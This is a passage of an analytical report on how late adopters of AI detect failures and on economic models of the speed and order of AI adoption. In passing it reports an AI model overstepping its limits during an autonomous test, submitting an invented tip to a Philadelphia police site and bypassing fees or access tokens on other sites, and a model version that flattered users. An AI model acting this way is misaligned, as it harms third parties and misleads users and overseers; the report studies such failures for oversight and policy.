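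Other legal errors leave no such trace. Hicks mentions AI-written arguments that quietly hurt the client. If a chatbot recommends a weak argument over a strong one and supports it with real cases, the client loses, and everyone may conclude that the claim was poor. *Texas Lawyer* reported the decline in fake citations in November 2026 under a headline suggesting that subtler errors may be taking their place. If so, the database could record fewer errors while clients did no better.

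The database is also of little use for choosing a product, because in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, nobody established which tool had produced the error. The number of known cases depends a good deal on who searches and how. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 confirmed and suspected British cases in October. A month later, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales for 2026 alone and found at least 25 cases in which undisclosed AI use or other AI problems had played a part.

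In one of those 25, a police officer investigating a serious assault gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother and asked it to write a statement for her that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal upheld the sentence but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Such statements contain no citations to look up, so nobody can find them by searching a case-law database.

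### Failures that reach institutions from outside

On the evening of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip claimed that the sender had seen a person who matched the description, near the street named on the page, at around the right time. 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News report, explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

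The tip went to spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and no homicide detective saw it. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police found it in their own records only after that. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The police had no part in the test, so caution about buying AI would not have prevented the tip. They would also have found it very hard to recognise the tip as an AI failure, because vague sightings near crime scenes are common on such sites. If it had got past the spam filter, a detective might have spent a morning on it and put it down to a mistaken witness. Nothing in the tip pointed to Anthropic, and only Anthropic had the evidence.

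Anthropic's report keeps the other institutions anonymous, at their request and because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. This is understandable, but it makes the report less useful to agencies that run similar websites. They can learn that a model bypassed a fee or an access token somewhere, but not whether their own site has the same weakness.

Courts are in a similar position, since they receive invented citations in other people's filings whether or not they use AI themselves. The people filing may not have meant to use AI either. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. According to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. Staff at an institution that forbids chatbots may therefore still read AI-written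 text at the top of their search results.

### Unofficial use

Staff commonly use AI tools without approval at institutions that are late to adopt them officially. In December 2025 Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 professionals and administrators at American hospitals and health systems. Forty per cent had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and 17 per cent had used one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. One in ten said they had used such a tool for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer sells AI tools to hospitals, so it has an interest in making unapproved ones look alarming. But people may hesitate to admit breaking their employer's rules, which would make the figures too low.

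Government employees also use AI unofficially. In a 2026 survey by Thomson Reuters, about 27 per cent of government professionals admitted using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned, compared with 34 per cent of professionals in general. In Canada, KPMG (2025) found that 22 per cent of public bodies had adopted AI, while half of the public servants who used it relied on publicly available tools. In a New Zealand union's survey of 900 public servants, reported by the NZ Herald, 94 per cent said that they used AI on their own initiative, and 58 per cent said that their employer had never told them what not to upload. Using a public tool on one's own initiative isn't always against the rules, so the Canadian and New Zealand figures may include permitted use, but both surveys show that official adoption dates can trail far behind actual use.

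AI failures during unofficial use are particularly hard to trace. If a doctor asks a chatbot on her phone about a dose and copies its wrong answer into the chart, the hospital's records show the error as hers. She may not realise that the chatbot caused it, and if she does, reporting it means admitting that she broke policy.

Banning an AI tool can reduce the harm it causes while making the remaining harm harder to detect. Suppose a hospital's staff use a chatbot 5,000 times a year, it fails once in 2,000 uses, and the hospital recognises 10 per cent of failures. The hospital has an average of 2.5 failures a year and a 22 per cent chance of recognising at least one in a given year. It then bans the chatbot. Use falls by 70 per cent, but the remaining users hide it, so the hospital learns of only 1 per cent of failures. It now has an average of 0.75 failures a year and a less than 1 per cent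 chance of learning about any of them.

The ban in this example prevents more than two thirds of the harm, which may be reason enough to have it. But the hospital's clean record afterwards would not show whether the tool is safe. The first failures may also involve a free consumer version of the model that no other hospital has tested. An approved tool with logs would make failures easier to see, though it would probably increase use and so might cause more of them.

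### What the incident databases miss

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures from every sector. The AI Incident Database, which dates from 2020, lists events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports of the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has used software since 2023 to scan the world's news for AI incidents and for hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. The rise could come from more failures, more use of AI or more interest from journalists.

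Both collections show that a kind of failure is possible and roughly when the press learned of it. Neither can give a failure rate, because neither has figures on use. Their reliance on news can also make late adopters look safer than they are, because journalists are less likely to cover a familiar failure. If a county hospital in 2030 has a failure that a university hospital described in 2026, few journalists will write about it. Charlotin's database has less of this bias because it includes court decisions however familiar the mistake, and it contains many repeats.

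Lists of AI failures can also include errors that AI did not cause. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes how, in December 2026, a private tracker listed a Nebraska criminal appeal among 48 documented incidents. The brief contained two invented citations, but the lawyer denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not establish where the citations came from. Her denial doesn't rule out AI, but people made citation errors long before ChatGPT, so assuming that AI was responsible will exaggerate the number of AI failures.

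Device reports depend less on what interests journalists, because manufacturers and hospitals are legally required to report some events. The search that found nothing for 826 of 903 AI devices suggests that these reports still have many gaps. They also don't cover the doctor's chatbot, which isn't an authorised medical device.

A developer, a customer, a boy's parents and opposing lawyers brought to light the four failures in the opening table. None was a hospital, bank or public agency reporting on a tool it had bought. Four cases chosen for their good documentation are weak evidence by themselves. But such institutions have the most to fear from blame, and the news-based databases would seldom include a failure that an institution chose to keep private.

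### Safe or blind

The absence of public AI failures in a sector is stronger evidence of safety when failures there are more likely to become public. Suppose a system's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 2,000 uses or one in 100,000, and a sector has used it 50,000 times with no public failure. If one in five failures normally becomes public, the probability that the system has the lower failure rate rises to 99 per cent. If only one in 1,000 does, the probability is 51 per cent, barely above the initial 50. The share that becomes public may be closer to one in five for invented citations in court, and is probably closer to one in 1,000 for hospital faults that look like ordinary illness.

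*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, discusses software that would check citations for the courts. A court could run such software on a random sample of its filings to estimate the rate of invented citations, including those that no judge or opponent had noticed. The equivalent for hospitals is an outside review of patient records, which costs far more. Bad advice from a chatbot on a phone may leave no records to review.

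Events since 2023 suggest that waiting to adopt AI helps when a fault is obvious to any user and the vendor can fix it for everyone, as with the deleted database and, probably, invented citations. Waiting seems unreliable as a general protection, because failures reached the Philadelphia police and the courts through other people's use of AI, staff in cautious institutions were already using unapproved tools, and hundreds of lawyers submitted invented citations even after a well-publicised warning.

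The record modestly favours the view that late adopters are exposed. Courts don't fit this view well, because they adopt late but still notice invented citations, since opponents check them. The exposure seems to come more from weak checking than from lateness. The published lists would look much the same whether AI in hospitals and agencies rarely failed or often failed unnoticed. The best reason to suspect that it often fails unnoticed is that researchers who looked for faults in hospitals, for instance at the Brigham and in Oregon, found ones that staff had missed for months or years.

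## What economic models say about the speed and order of adoption

If many AI faults in hospitals and agencies go unnoticed, it matters who adopts first and how quickly the rest follow. Since 2023 economists have modelled these choices from the viewpoint of a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses, whereas each hospital in the earlier waiting game considered only its own. Their advice ranges from decades of delay to immediate adoption, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful. Some assume learning by waiting, in which harms come to light over time even if use doesn't increase, while others assume learning by doing, in which harms come to light only through use.

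### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new one will lead to a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. If it does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, which varies by sector and grows as the technology improves. Only some sectors can then go back to the old technology.

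Let *μ* be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. It changes at the rate

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*),

where *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming. In their numerical example, *μ* starts at 20 per cent and *λ* is 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years on average. After 20 quiet years *μ* is 8 per cent, and after 40 it is 3 per cent. It would fall just as far if no sector had touched the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

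A sector should switch once its damage, measured as a multiple of what the new technology produces there, is below a threshold *L*. If the technology suits all sectors equally well, the threshold is

*L* = 1 + (*ρ* − *g*ₙ) × [(1 − 1/*R*)/(*μλη*) − 1/(*R*(*ρ* − *g*ₒ))].

Here *R* is the quality of the new technology relative to the old, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies, *ρ* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and *η* is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. In years without a disaster, *μ* falls and *R* rises. Both changes raise the threshold, so sectors adopt in order of potential damage, with the most dangerous last.

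In the example, damage ranges from one to five times output, *ρ* is 4 per cent, *η* is one half and the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. With these values, the formula gives the following shares of sectors that should have adopted.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
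| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower-improving technology and almost 60 with the faster-improving one. Adoption of the faster one takes longer because it would do more damage in a disaster, and because its benefits grow almost as quickly as the planner discounts them, so delay reduces their value only slightly. This result depends on the damage being larger than what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

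The planner in this model is risk-neutral, but she still waits for decades because some sectors could not undo their adoption. An institution that adopts late is therefore not necessarily giving up expected benefit.

Private firms adopt too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. In a second example, a firm bears the square root of the damage, so it bears 2 in a sector where the damage is 4. Under the model's formula, full adoption then comes after about 30 years instead of 43 with the slower technology, and about 40 instead of 59 with the faster one.

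Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Suppose damage is 4 in social media, where companies bear 1.1 of it, and 1.5 in warehousing, where firms bear 1.4. With the slower technology, the planner would let warehouses adopt in about year 24 and social media in about year 40. Without intervention, social media companies adopt in about year 20, ahead of the warehouses. A single tax on all users would delay both but leave social media first.

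To change the order in which sectors adopt, a government needs either a different tax for each sector or what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox. The sandbox lets sectors with little potential for harm adopt freely and bars the others from adopting until a set date. They prove that some sandbox of this kind always improves on no regulation if firms bear less than the full damage.

They also assume that no adopter fears a disaster more than society should. An official might well do so if she would lose her job over a failure but not over a missed benefit. Her agency would then adopt too late, and the sandbox would not speed it up.

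Late adopters in this model benefit from waiting but not from other institutions going first, because learning depends only on the passage of time. Computer-aided mammography fits this poorly, since no one would have discovered that the software led to extra women being called back for tests if no clinic had used it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use may help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but they leave the question for future work.

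### Learning by doing

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a planner who can learn whether a technology is harmful only by allowing its use. In each of two periods, the planner chooses what share *x* of the possible use to allow. Each unit of use brings a benefit *b*. If the technology is harmful, which has probability *μ*, each unit also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner discovers a real harm by the end of the first period with probability equal to that period's *x*, so full use always reveals it and half use reveals it half the time.

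Suppose each unit of use brings a benefit of 1 and, with probability *μ*, damage of 5. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first (the discount factor, *δ*). If the planner can't learn anything, each unit is worth 1 − 5*μ* on average, so adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 20 per cent.

Now suppose that she can learn and that adoption is reversible, meaning that everyone can stop once the harm is known. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.5 on average in the first period. In the second, there is a 70 per cent chance that the technology is safe and brings a benefit of 1, which adds 0.63 after discounting. The total is a gain of 0.13. More generally, full adoption pays if

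(*b* − *μd*) + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0,

which holds up to *μ* = (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*), or about 32 per cent in the example. Partial adoption is never better than both extremes. The January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator of this limit, which would put it at 46 per cent, but its own assumptions give 32.

If adoption cannot be undone, whatever share the planner allows in the first period continues in the second, harmful or not. Her expected total is then

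(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The last term is the value of learning. It is zero at *x* = 0, where she learns nothing, and also at *x* = 1, where she learns everything but has nothing left to hold back. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best first step,

*x* = ½ + (*b* − *μd*) / [2*δμ*(*d* − *b*)].

In the example, full adoption is best only up to a 12 per cent chance of harm. At 15 per cent, the best first step is 73 per cent of possible use, and at 20 per cent it is half. Above 20 per cent, a first step of between 40 and 50 per cent is still better than never adopting, until the chance of harm reaches about 23 per cent. Beyond that, the planner should never adopt. The manuscript's formulas put this limit at 27 per cent because they leave out the comparison with never adopting.

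Gans also models the other learning assumption, which he calls lab learning. Under this assumption, a laboratory finds a real harm with a fixed probability, whatever the level of use. The table compares the assumptions, with the laboratory's probability set at one half.

| How the planner learns | First period, if adoption can be undone | First period, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't | Adopt fully up to a 20% chance of harm | Adopt fully up to 20% |
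| From a laboratory | Adopt fully up to 20% | Adopt fully up to 15%, otherwise wait |
| From use | Adopt fully up to 32% | Adopt fully up to 12%, partly up to 23% |

According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, learning from use turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That holds when people can stop using the technology. When they cannot, it holds only for a planner who expects the technology to do more harm than good on average, which in the example means a chance of harm above 20 per cent. A trial can be worth a small expected loss to that planner. A more hopeful planner has a reason to keep some institutions from adopting the technology at first.

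The learning assumption that fits AI better depends on the harm. Gans expects laboratory testing to work well where a product behaves the same way in testing as in the world, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to it. Past failures mostly fit this expectation. A version of GPT-4o that flattered users passed OpenAI's tests, and much of the trouble in Pittsburgh came from how the hospital had rearranged its work around the ordering system. But Anthropic found several kinds of misbehaviour by rereading transcripts of its own tests, before any customer reported them.

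Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a rule that lies between the two assumptions. The regulator either allows a product's immediate release or requires a trial with limited use, then decides whether to release the product publicly or withdraw it. This works like Gans's partial first step, except that users in a trial can presumably still stop using the product.

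Institutions also have some choice over whether they can undo adoption. Stanford's children's hospital kept paper orders for premature babies while its new system was too slow for them, which it could not have done if it had thrown out its paper forms. Gans applies the same idea to AI and suggests public funding for designs other than the dominant one, so that there is something to switch to.

### A speed limit that changes with the news

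A government rarely knows as much about a technology as the company developing it, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this problem. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The firm learns both as the scale grows and as time passes, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also keener than society to scale up, because it bears less of the harm or collects more of the gain. The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or exactly how keen it is.

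In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator can use any mixture of taxes, subsidies and caps, and wants the policy that does best when the firm's knowledge and motives are as unfavourable as they could be. They prove that an adaptive speed limit achieves this. The regulator works out how quickly she would scale up the technology herself, using only what she knows, and forbids the firm to be ahead of that path at any date. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and can choose freely. The cap changes when the regulator's own information changes.

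The proof starts from the possibility that the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, no policy can do better than the regulator steering the technology herself, so what she would achieve is the most any policy can guarantee. The cap guarantees as much because the firm either goes up to the cap, as the regulator would have done, or stops earlier. If it stops earlier, it has seen something that makes even an eager firm hold back, and society, which is less eager, would want to hold back too.

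Gans gives a rough numerical illustration in which the regulator puts the chance of harm at 15 per cent and adoption is irreversible. She caps first-period use at 73 per cent and raises the cap to 100 per cent if no harm appears. Without the cap, a firm that bears half the damage would have gone straight to 100 per cent. If the firm concludes from its private tests that harm is 60 per cent likely, it stops by itself. If it concludes that the chance is 30 per cent, it still goes up to the cap, although society would be better off without the technology. The regulator cannot prevent this without knowing what the firm knows. But on average, across everything the firm might have found, society does at least as well as it would if she alone decided the level of use.

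Other policies can match this guarantee in theory, for instance by making the firm pay less the further it scales up. This would reward the firm for ignoring bad news, so the regulator would want to cancel the policy partway through. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the plain cap is the only policy that both achieves the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. The result also holds if slower scaling gives researchers time to make a harmful technology safe.

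### When some adopters see more than others

None of the three models distinguishes adopters by their ability to detect harm. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has sectors that differ in how much damage they would suffer, Gans's has a single quantity of use, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's has a firm and a regulator. In all three, a unit of use provides as much information at an eighty-bed hospital with no analyst as it does at Stanford.

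Gans's model needs only one change to correct this. The change is an addition made here, and does not come from any of the three papers. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of all possible use that takes place at institutions of type *i*, and *c*ᵢ the chance that they would recognise the harm, as in the earlier detection formula. Replace Gans's probability of discovery, *x*, with

*c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … = Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

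Benefits and damage still depend on total use. If every *c*ᵢ is 1, this is Gans's original model.

Suppose half of all possible use is at hospitals that recognise harm 90 per cent of the time, and half at hospitals that recognise it 5 per cent of the time. The chance of harm is 25 per cent, adoption is reversible, and the other numbers are as before. In the second period, every hospital adopts if adoption still looks worthwhile.

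| Who adopts in the first period | Chance of discovering a real harm | First period | Second period, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The hospitals with good detection | 45% | −0.125 | +0.18 | +0.055 |
| The hospitals with poor detection | 2.5% | −0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Everybody | 47.5% | −0.25 | +0.20 | −0.05 |

In Gans's original model, full early adoption at these odds would yield a gain of 0.425. In this version, early adoption is worthwhile only if the hospitals with good detection adopt first and the others wait. If the others also adopt early, the expected loss in the first period doubles, while the chance of discovery rises by only 2.5 percentage points.

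An institution's early use is worth its cost in this example only if

*c*ᵢ > (*μd* − *b*) / [*δμ*(*d* − *b*)],

which comes to about 28 per cent. If the weaker hospitals could recognise harm half the time, all the hospitals should start together, with a total gain of 0.155. Ten extra points of detection at the stronger hospitals would be worth 0.045, nearly as much as the whole gain from letting them go first. Better monitoring at hospitals that already use the technology can therefore be worth far more than extra users.

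The order matters in a different way if adoption is irreversible. At an 18 per cent chance of harm, each unit of use is beneficial on average, so the planner will want to adopt at some point. Starting with the stronger hospitals is worth 0.29, starting with all hospitals at once 0.19, and starting with the weaker hospitals 0.15. Starting with the weaker hospitals, which are least able to detect harm, is worse than starting with all of them because it delays half the benefit and teaches the planner almost nothing.

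The stronger hospitals ought to adopt first but may not want to. In the reversible example, they lose 0.125 in the first period and later gain 0.09, half of the total 0.18, which leaves them 0.035 worse off than if nobody had adopted. The weaker hospitals gain the other 0.09 without risking anything. Somebody would have to pay the stronger hospitals or share their losses to get them to go first.

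The extension treats *c*ᵢ as fixed, but institutions can get better at detecting failures, and waiting may not help them do so. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models one firm that can wait, run a small pilot or deploy fully, and the firm learns nothing about its own organisation while it waits. High values of *c*ᵢ, such as 90 per cent, may also be optimistic for AI. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), even sophisticated users are slow to learn where a system fails when its reliability varies sharply across many kinds of task.

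If a harm arises only at the weaker hospitals, the planner can't discover it from use at the stronger ones. The planner can then either improve detection at the weaker hospitals before they adopt, or start with a few of them and provide the analysts they lack.

The change also affects the speed limit. A cap on total scale applies equally to hospitals that check their results and hospitals that don't. The regulator learns much less if the first 10 per cent of use takes place at hospitals that don't check, so in that case she should raise the cap more slowly.

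### When no news is not good news

In both Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's, no news is good news, because every period without a visible harm makes the technology look safer. After a quiet first period, the chance of harm falls from *μ* to

*μ*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *μs*),

where *s* is the chance that a real harm would have come to light. If *s* is zero, silence changes nothing.

Suppose the weaker half of the hospitals adopt first, when the chance of harm is 25 per cent, and the planner wrongly assumes they would recognise every harm they met. She then takes *s* to be 50 per cent, and after a quiet period she lowers her estimate of the chance of harm to 14 per cent. Since this is below 20 per cent, she extends the technology to everybody, expecting to gain 0.29 per unit of use. But *s* was really 2.5 per cent, so the chance of harm is still 24.5 per cent and she loses 0.23 per unit on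 average.

Waiting longer does little to show whether a technology is safe if people rarely recognise the disasters it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people recognise a disaster when it happens. In their example, the chance of a disaster drops from 20 to 3 per cent after 40 years with no recognised disaster, and 78 per cent of sectors should have adopted the slower technology by then. If people would recognise only one disaster in ten, the chance after those 40 years is still about 19 per cent, and in most of those cases the harm is already under way. The assumption is reasonable for a cyberattack that stops production in many sectors, but poor for software that slightly raises the death rate on a ward.

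Public records suggest that organisations seldom detect their own AI failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found that internal monitoring had detected 24 of 480 AI incidents, or 5 per cent. This makes it unsafe to assume that an adopter's own monitoring would have detected a failure, but the figure is not an estimate of *c*ᵢ, because public incident lists omit failures that companies fixed privately or never noticed.

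An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), describes a related danger called weak optimism. A firm that has seen no disaster becomes just confident enough to continue, while a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. This is most likely when harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic or a market crash, because there are few small warnings first. The resulting losses have no upper limit under a simple tax on development, but a hard cap limits them because it applies however confident the firm becomes.

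A cap gives less protection if the regulator is overconfident. An adaptive cap rises as she becomes more optimistic. If her optimism comes from years without reported problems at institutions that would not have noticed them, the cap rises without good reason.

In their 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo say that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI now seems premature, because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm". Three years without reports of such harm is real evidence against harms as conspicuous as a pandemic or a market crash, though not enough to rule out a rare event. It is much weaker evidence against harms that can be mistaken for ordinary illness or a weak legal claim.

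## Ways to order the deployment of advanced AI

Governments, vendors and hospitals only partly control the order in which hospitals deploy advanced AI, unlike the planner in an economic model, who can decide it. They have proposed or tried several ways to influence that order.

| What goes first | Can the first users see failures? | Do their findings transfer? | Can they undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
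| Low-stakes uses | Often, if somebody outside checks the results | Poorly to high-stakes uses | Usually |
| Institutions that can check | More often than others | Mainly to similar institutions | Yes, if they keep the old method |
| Defenders against attacks | Yes, for security holes | Yes, once everyone installs the repairs | The supplier can withdraw access but not what people have learned |
| Supervised trials | Yes, while somebody reviews each case | To cases like those in the trial | Yes |
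| A small share of all use, under a rising cap | Only if somebody checks | To the next step, unless scale causes the fault | Yes, unless the public can download the model |

### Low-stakes uses first

American hospitals already lean this way. Between 2023 and 2024, their use of predictive AI grew fastest in billing, followed at some distance by appointment scheduling, where it rose 16 percentage points, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap*. The association thinks hospitals hold back on using AI to recommend treatments because clinicians lack confidence in the recommendations, though many hospitals already use it for this.

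Billing errors tend to be noticed because an insurer refuses the bill or a patient complains. Scheduling errors are harder to see. Some clinics book two patients into one slot when software predicts that one of them won't come. If both come, one has to wait, and to the staff it looks like an ordinary busy morning. It is also hard to sort uses by their stakes. Michigan's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, did office work, but it wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

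Consumer products have exposed some AI faults without much damage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention two examples. "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, misbehaved in long conversations, and its developers evidently hadn't expected conversations of more than a few turns. Apparently nobody had tested Google's Gemini image generator on historical figures. Both failures were obvious to anyone looking at the screen. A hospital that first uses AI for billing will learn how a vendor handles complaints and how to keep logs, but not whether the vendor's treatment advice suits its patients.

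OpenAI would sort AI by the power of the model instead of by its use. Its *AI progress and recommendations* argues that AI at roughly the level of late 2025 "should diffuse everywhere" with very little new regulation, and treats superintelligence as a separate case. But a weak model advising on drug doses in a hospital with no analyst may do more harm than a much stronger one drafting letters.

### Institutions that can check first

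Medicare has ordered the adoption of a medical procedure this way. In the procedure, doctors insert a heart valve through a blood vessel, without opening the chest. Since 2012 Medicare has paid for it only at hospitals that have an experienced team and enter their patients in a national registry. In 2019 Sreekanth Vemulapalli and colleagues used the registry's records of 113,662 procedures at 555 hospitals to compare death rates. After adjustment for differences between patients, 3.19 per cent died within 30 days at the hospitals that did the fewest procedures, and 2.66 per cent at those that did the most. Detecting a gap that small takes about 16,000 patients in each group, so no single hospital could have found it.

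The valve rule worked through payment, and Medicare has less leverage over software that a hospital buys from its own budget and runs on every patient. The ordering also disadvantages patients at hospitals that go last. The American Hospital Association warns that the technology gap between large systems and rural or independent hospitals could become a gap in care. In 2024, 56 per cent of rural hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 81 per cent of urban ones.

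AI developers are the first institutions to use any new model, and they have the fullest records of what it does. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The false tip to the Philadelphia police sat in Anthropic's logs for 72 days before anyone there found it, so the wait will help only if people or software review the transcripts during that time.

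Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company to verify safety practices and report incidents. They would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. If the company cannot stop them from publishing, this could make whoever finds a failure less likely to be blamed for it.

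### Defenders first

A model that finds security holes in software is useful both to people who want to repair them and to people who want to exploit them. Anthropic therefore released one model in two forms on 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with fewer restrictions. Earlier that year, Anthropic gave selected organisations an unreleased model through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

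Defenders can confirm a security hole by testing it, and a repair to shared software protects everyone who installs it. If defenders have a six-month head start on attackers, but the software's maker takes two months to repair a hole and a hospital takes eight more to install the repair, attackers have four months to exploit the hole. The hospital could be worse off than if nobody had found the hole, since published repairs show attackers where to look. Slow updating can cancel the benefit of other people's discoveries, as with WannaCry in 2017.

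The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, calls such programmes "important but insufficient on their own". Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, and schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies are poorly defended. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for these institutions, and rewards for people who report security flaws in software outside the technology industry.

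Restricting access to advanced AI may matter less than it seems. Programs that automatically search for security holes have outperformed unaided experts for years. Anyone can download them, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. A small hospital has less of this advantage because it can't inspect most of the software it runs.

Having two forms of the model also limits what one group of users can learn for the other. A research laboratory that uses Mythos won't discover how often Fable's safeguards refuse a hospital's legitimate questions about infections.

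### Supervised trials

Regulators usually use "sandbox" more narrowly than Acemoglu and Lensman do, to mean a trial in which a company runs a new product under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed. Utah announced such a trial in January 2026 with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews repeat prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the AI would then work alone.

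If a system handles 250 prescription renewals without an error, the rule of three puts its error rate below about 1 in 83, with 95 per cent confidence. An error that occurs once in 2,000 renewals has only a 12 per cent chance of appearing in those 250. Renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and patients can go back to asking a doctor. But a rare error is more likely to appear later, when more people have used the system and supervision is looser.

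Britain's medicines regulator runs AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI, mainly to work out what evidence regulators should require. One of the first products in the sandbox was a service that monitors hospitals' AI tools for declining performance, which a hospital without analysts might well want to buy. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) recommends that American government agencies have controlled testing environments for AI agents. Companies usually volunteer for sandboxes, so their products may perform better than those of competitors that stay out.

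### A capped rate of scaling

Regulators can also let everyone start but limit how fast use grows. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend adjusting the cap as evidence comes in, but don't specify where to set it, who should decide or how to enforce it.

Self-driving cars have come closest to this in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much developers could expand driving at each stage. California gave out permits in stages, and in August 2023 it let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. The state suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

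The permits made it possible to take the whole fleet off the road within weeks. The failure needed an unlikely chain of events, so a longer trial with a few cars would probably have missed it. The state also said that Cruise did not at first show it the part of the video in which the car dragged a pedestrian. A regulator that adjusts a cap based on evidence depends on the company for some of that evidence.

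OpenAI applies a similar idea to successive models. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes "iterative deployment", in which the company releases each system and uses what it learns to make the next one safer. The document contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to withhold its early model GPT-2 at first for fear of misuse. Iterative deployment relies on AI progressing fairly smoothly. If a new model differs sharply from the last one, experience with the old model is a poor guide, as it was for hospitals that moved between versions of the sepsis model.

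### Does slow uptake protect anyone?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take decades to change the economy, partly because cautious institutions adopt it slowly. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason institutions keep these methods, since testers can't foresee every condition in which a complex model will run. They expect slow adoption to remain normal wherever mistakes are serious, and regulators to enforce it.

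*AI as Normal Technology* does not recommend delaying deployment for its own sake. The essay takes seriously the complaint that rules for high-risk AI may be too burdensome, and Narayanan's slides on it advise policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion".

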